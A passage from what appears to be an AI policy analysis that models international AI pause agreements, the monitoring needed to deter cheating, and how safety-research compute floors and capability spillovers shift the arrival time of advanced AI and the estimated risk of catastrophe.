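The left side is the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating, where w is the number of months in which the other side can still respond. The right side is the most monitoring a country would pay for, where η is the cost per unit. A higher c helps by making cheating less tempting and by justifying more monitoring.

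In Gan's example c is 2.5, b is 3.2, r is 1 and η is 27, so each country needs at least 6.9 months to respond. A secret programme started later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster, so the response time falls below this minimum after 18.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research, the lower risk raises c to about 2.6 and the agreement can last 25.5 months.

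A capability spillover could raise c too, but a cheating country could use the same findings. If complying and cheating both became worth 0.1 more, the agreement would last about 22 months, still longer than before. The gain would shrink further if the findings helped a secret programme catch up sooner. Unequal benefits are worse for the agreement, which lasts only 10.8 months when one country expects 55% of the strategic control after a race instead of half, because the other country has less to gain from complying. These payoffs are invented, and a company under a national floor would face fines as well as a rival's response. Still, because every party must benefit, the company with the least to gain matters more than the average one.

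Safety progress may improve compliance more than spillovers do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed speed. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. Faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which they hold back voluntarily, although racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Spillovers that a company keeps secret would have a similar effect.

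Carlsmith sees more hope for restraint than there is in a model where each side always gains by cheating. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one side rushes, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither does. Each side may then prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. If companies see the danger this way, they need confidence in one another more than they need compensation, and a small spillover helps mainly by making rivals' continued compliance more believable.

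### What follows at different levels of spillover

The table applies Gan's equations to a floor that raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute. Without the floor, AI reaches the final level after 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The amount learned from safety research is the same in every row.

| χ | Arrival if capability research pays | Risk | Arrival if customers pay | Risk |
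|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 months | 36% | 18.0 months | 46% |
| 0.2 | 20.2 months | 39% | 17.6 months | 47% |
| 0.5 | 19.2 months | 42% | 17.0 months | 49% |
| 1 | 18.0 months | 46% | 16.3 months | 52% |

When χ is below about 0.1, spillovers are a weak reason to oppose a floor, whichever of the two aims one has. For someone who wants delay, where the compute comes from matters much more.

With χ between 0.2 and 0.5, a person who wants delay should support a floor only if most of its compute comes from capability research, and should expect one to two months of delay instead of three. Raising the floor or capping capability research would restore the lost delay. A person who wants knowledge should still support the floor, whether its compute comes from capability research or from serving customers, but should check that companies are choosing projects that teach them something about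 safety. Anyone who cares about both has to choose a value for C. If C is 10, a floor whose compute comes from serving customers does more harm than good over much of this range of χ.

When χ is near 1, a floor is the wrong way to achieve delay, whoever pays for it. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, the AI Futures Project's simplest option, would be better. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Someone who wants knowledge could still favour a floor, because the risk in the table falls even at this level of χ. But a floor filled with such profitable work may add little to the knowledge companies would have produced anyway.
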